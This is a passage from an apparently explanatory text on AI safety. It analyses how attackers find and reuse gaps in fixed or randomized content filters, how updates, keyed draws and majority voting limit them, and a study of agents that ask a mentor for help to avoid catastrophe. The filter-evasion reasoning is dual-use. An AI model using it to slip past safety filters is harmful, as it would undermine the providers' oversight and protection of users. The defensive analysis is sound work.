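or about 9 percent. However, if the filter mistakenly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, the same penalty excludes 63 percent of innocent users within 1,000 requests. A provider could instead have a person review blocked requests before excluding anyone, which costs time.

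Regular updates help a fixed filter by closing gaps that attackers have found. Suppose the filter's gaps let through a random 1 percent of requests, and each update replaces them with new gaps of the same size. An attacker who looks for a gap and then reuses it succeeds in about 90 percent of attempts if the provider updates the filter every 1,000 attempts. The success rate falls to 22 percent with an update every 50 attempts, 5 percent with one every 10, and 1 percent with one after every attempt, which is the same rate as for a randomized filter.

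### Reproducibility and equal treatment

With a randomized filter, two people who send the same harmless request may get different answers. This is a minor nuisance for someone who can resend the request, but a more serious objection when a classifier helps decide who gets a loan or medical treatment. Randomization also makes errors harder to investigate, though a provider that stores its random draws can reproduce each decision.

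A provider can treat identical requests alike by calculating each draw from the text of the request and a secret key. Resending a blocked request is then pointless because it gets the same draw. But changing a single word produces a new draw, and a request that gets through will keep getting through until the provider changes the key.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) also argues that a classifier used for critical decisions should always give the same input the same label. It shows how to convert a randomized classifier into a fixed one by making several draws in advance and using the majority label. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of the attacker's options.

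Suppose an attacker can alter a picture in a billion ways, and each altered version fools the randomized classifier with probability at most 10 percent. If the classifier's random draws are made in advance and the majority of 101 draws decides, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of any version fooling the majority is less than 1 in 100,000. Even an attacker who knew the draws and tried every version would almost certainly fail. The method doesn't help against alterations that fool the classifier more than half the time, because the majority would usually be wrong too.

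### Irreparable errors

Low regret is not enough when a single mistake can do irreparable harm. A regret of 59 over 10,000 rounds is less than 0.6 percent per round, but if each point of loss were a fatal accident, it would mean 59 more deaths than with the best action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore study a different goal. In their model, the payoff μ_t in round t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximize the product

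μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T,

which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each of 10,000 rounds has only about a 0.005 percent chance of getting through all of them. To have a 99 percent chance, it must be about 99.9999 percent safe in each round.

Trial and error is too dangerous here, so the agent can ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI system. The mentor shows what they would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole game minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the game gets longer, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

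They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If x and x′ are two situations described by lists of numbers, using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. This is demanding for written requests, because one word can make a harmless request dangerous, and the measure of distance would have to place the two versions far apart.

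Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general (Theorem 4.1). If the agent asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor never would.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. The adversary divides this range into many sections and picks which of two actions is safe in each. The agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one. With 1,000 sections, 100 questions and L = 1, the agent has to guess in at least 900 sections and is wrong in about 4,500 of 10,000 rounds. A wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 0.00025, but the agent's chance of avoiding one over all 10,000 rounds is about a third. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, that chance falls to about 0.001 percent.

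The positive result, Theorem 5.2, also assumes that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in ordinary online learning. For some classes, the adversary must also be limited to choosing a probability distribution from which each situation is drawn, and that distribution can't be too concentrated on a few possibilities. Under these assumptions, the agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero.

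The algorithm uses a version of Hedge to choose among possible policies, and asks the mentor for help in randomly chosen rounds to update its weights. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be, which randomness alone would not do.

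The guarantee improves slowly when situations are complex. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, if each situation is described by one number, the regret is of order T^(−1/3) and the number of questions grows like T^(5/6). With ten numbers, these become T^(−1/21) and T^(41/42), so halving the regret takes about two million times as many rounds. The guarantee also depends on the mentor, since an agent that matches a careless mentor is careless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor is almost always safe in it.
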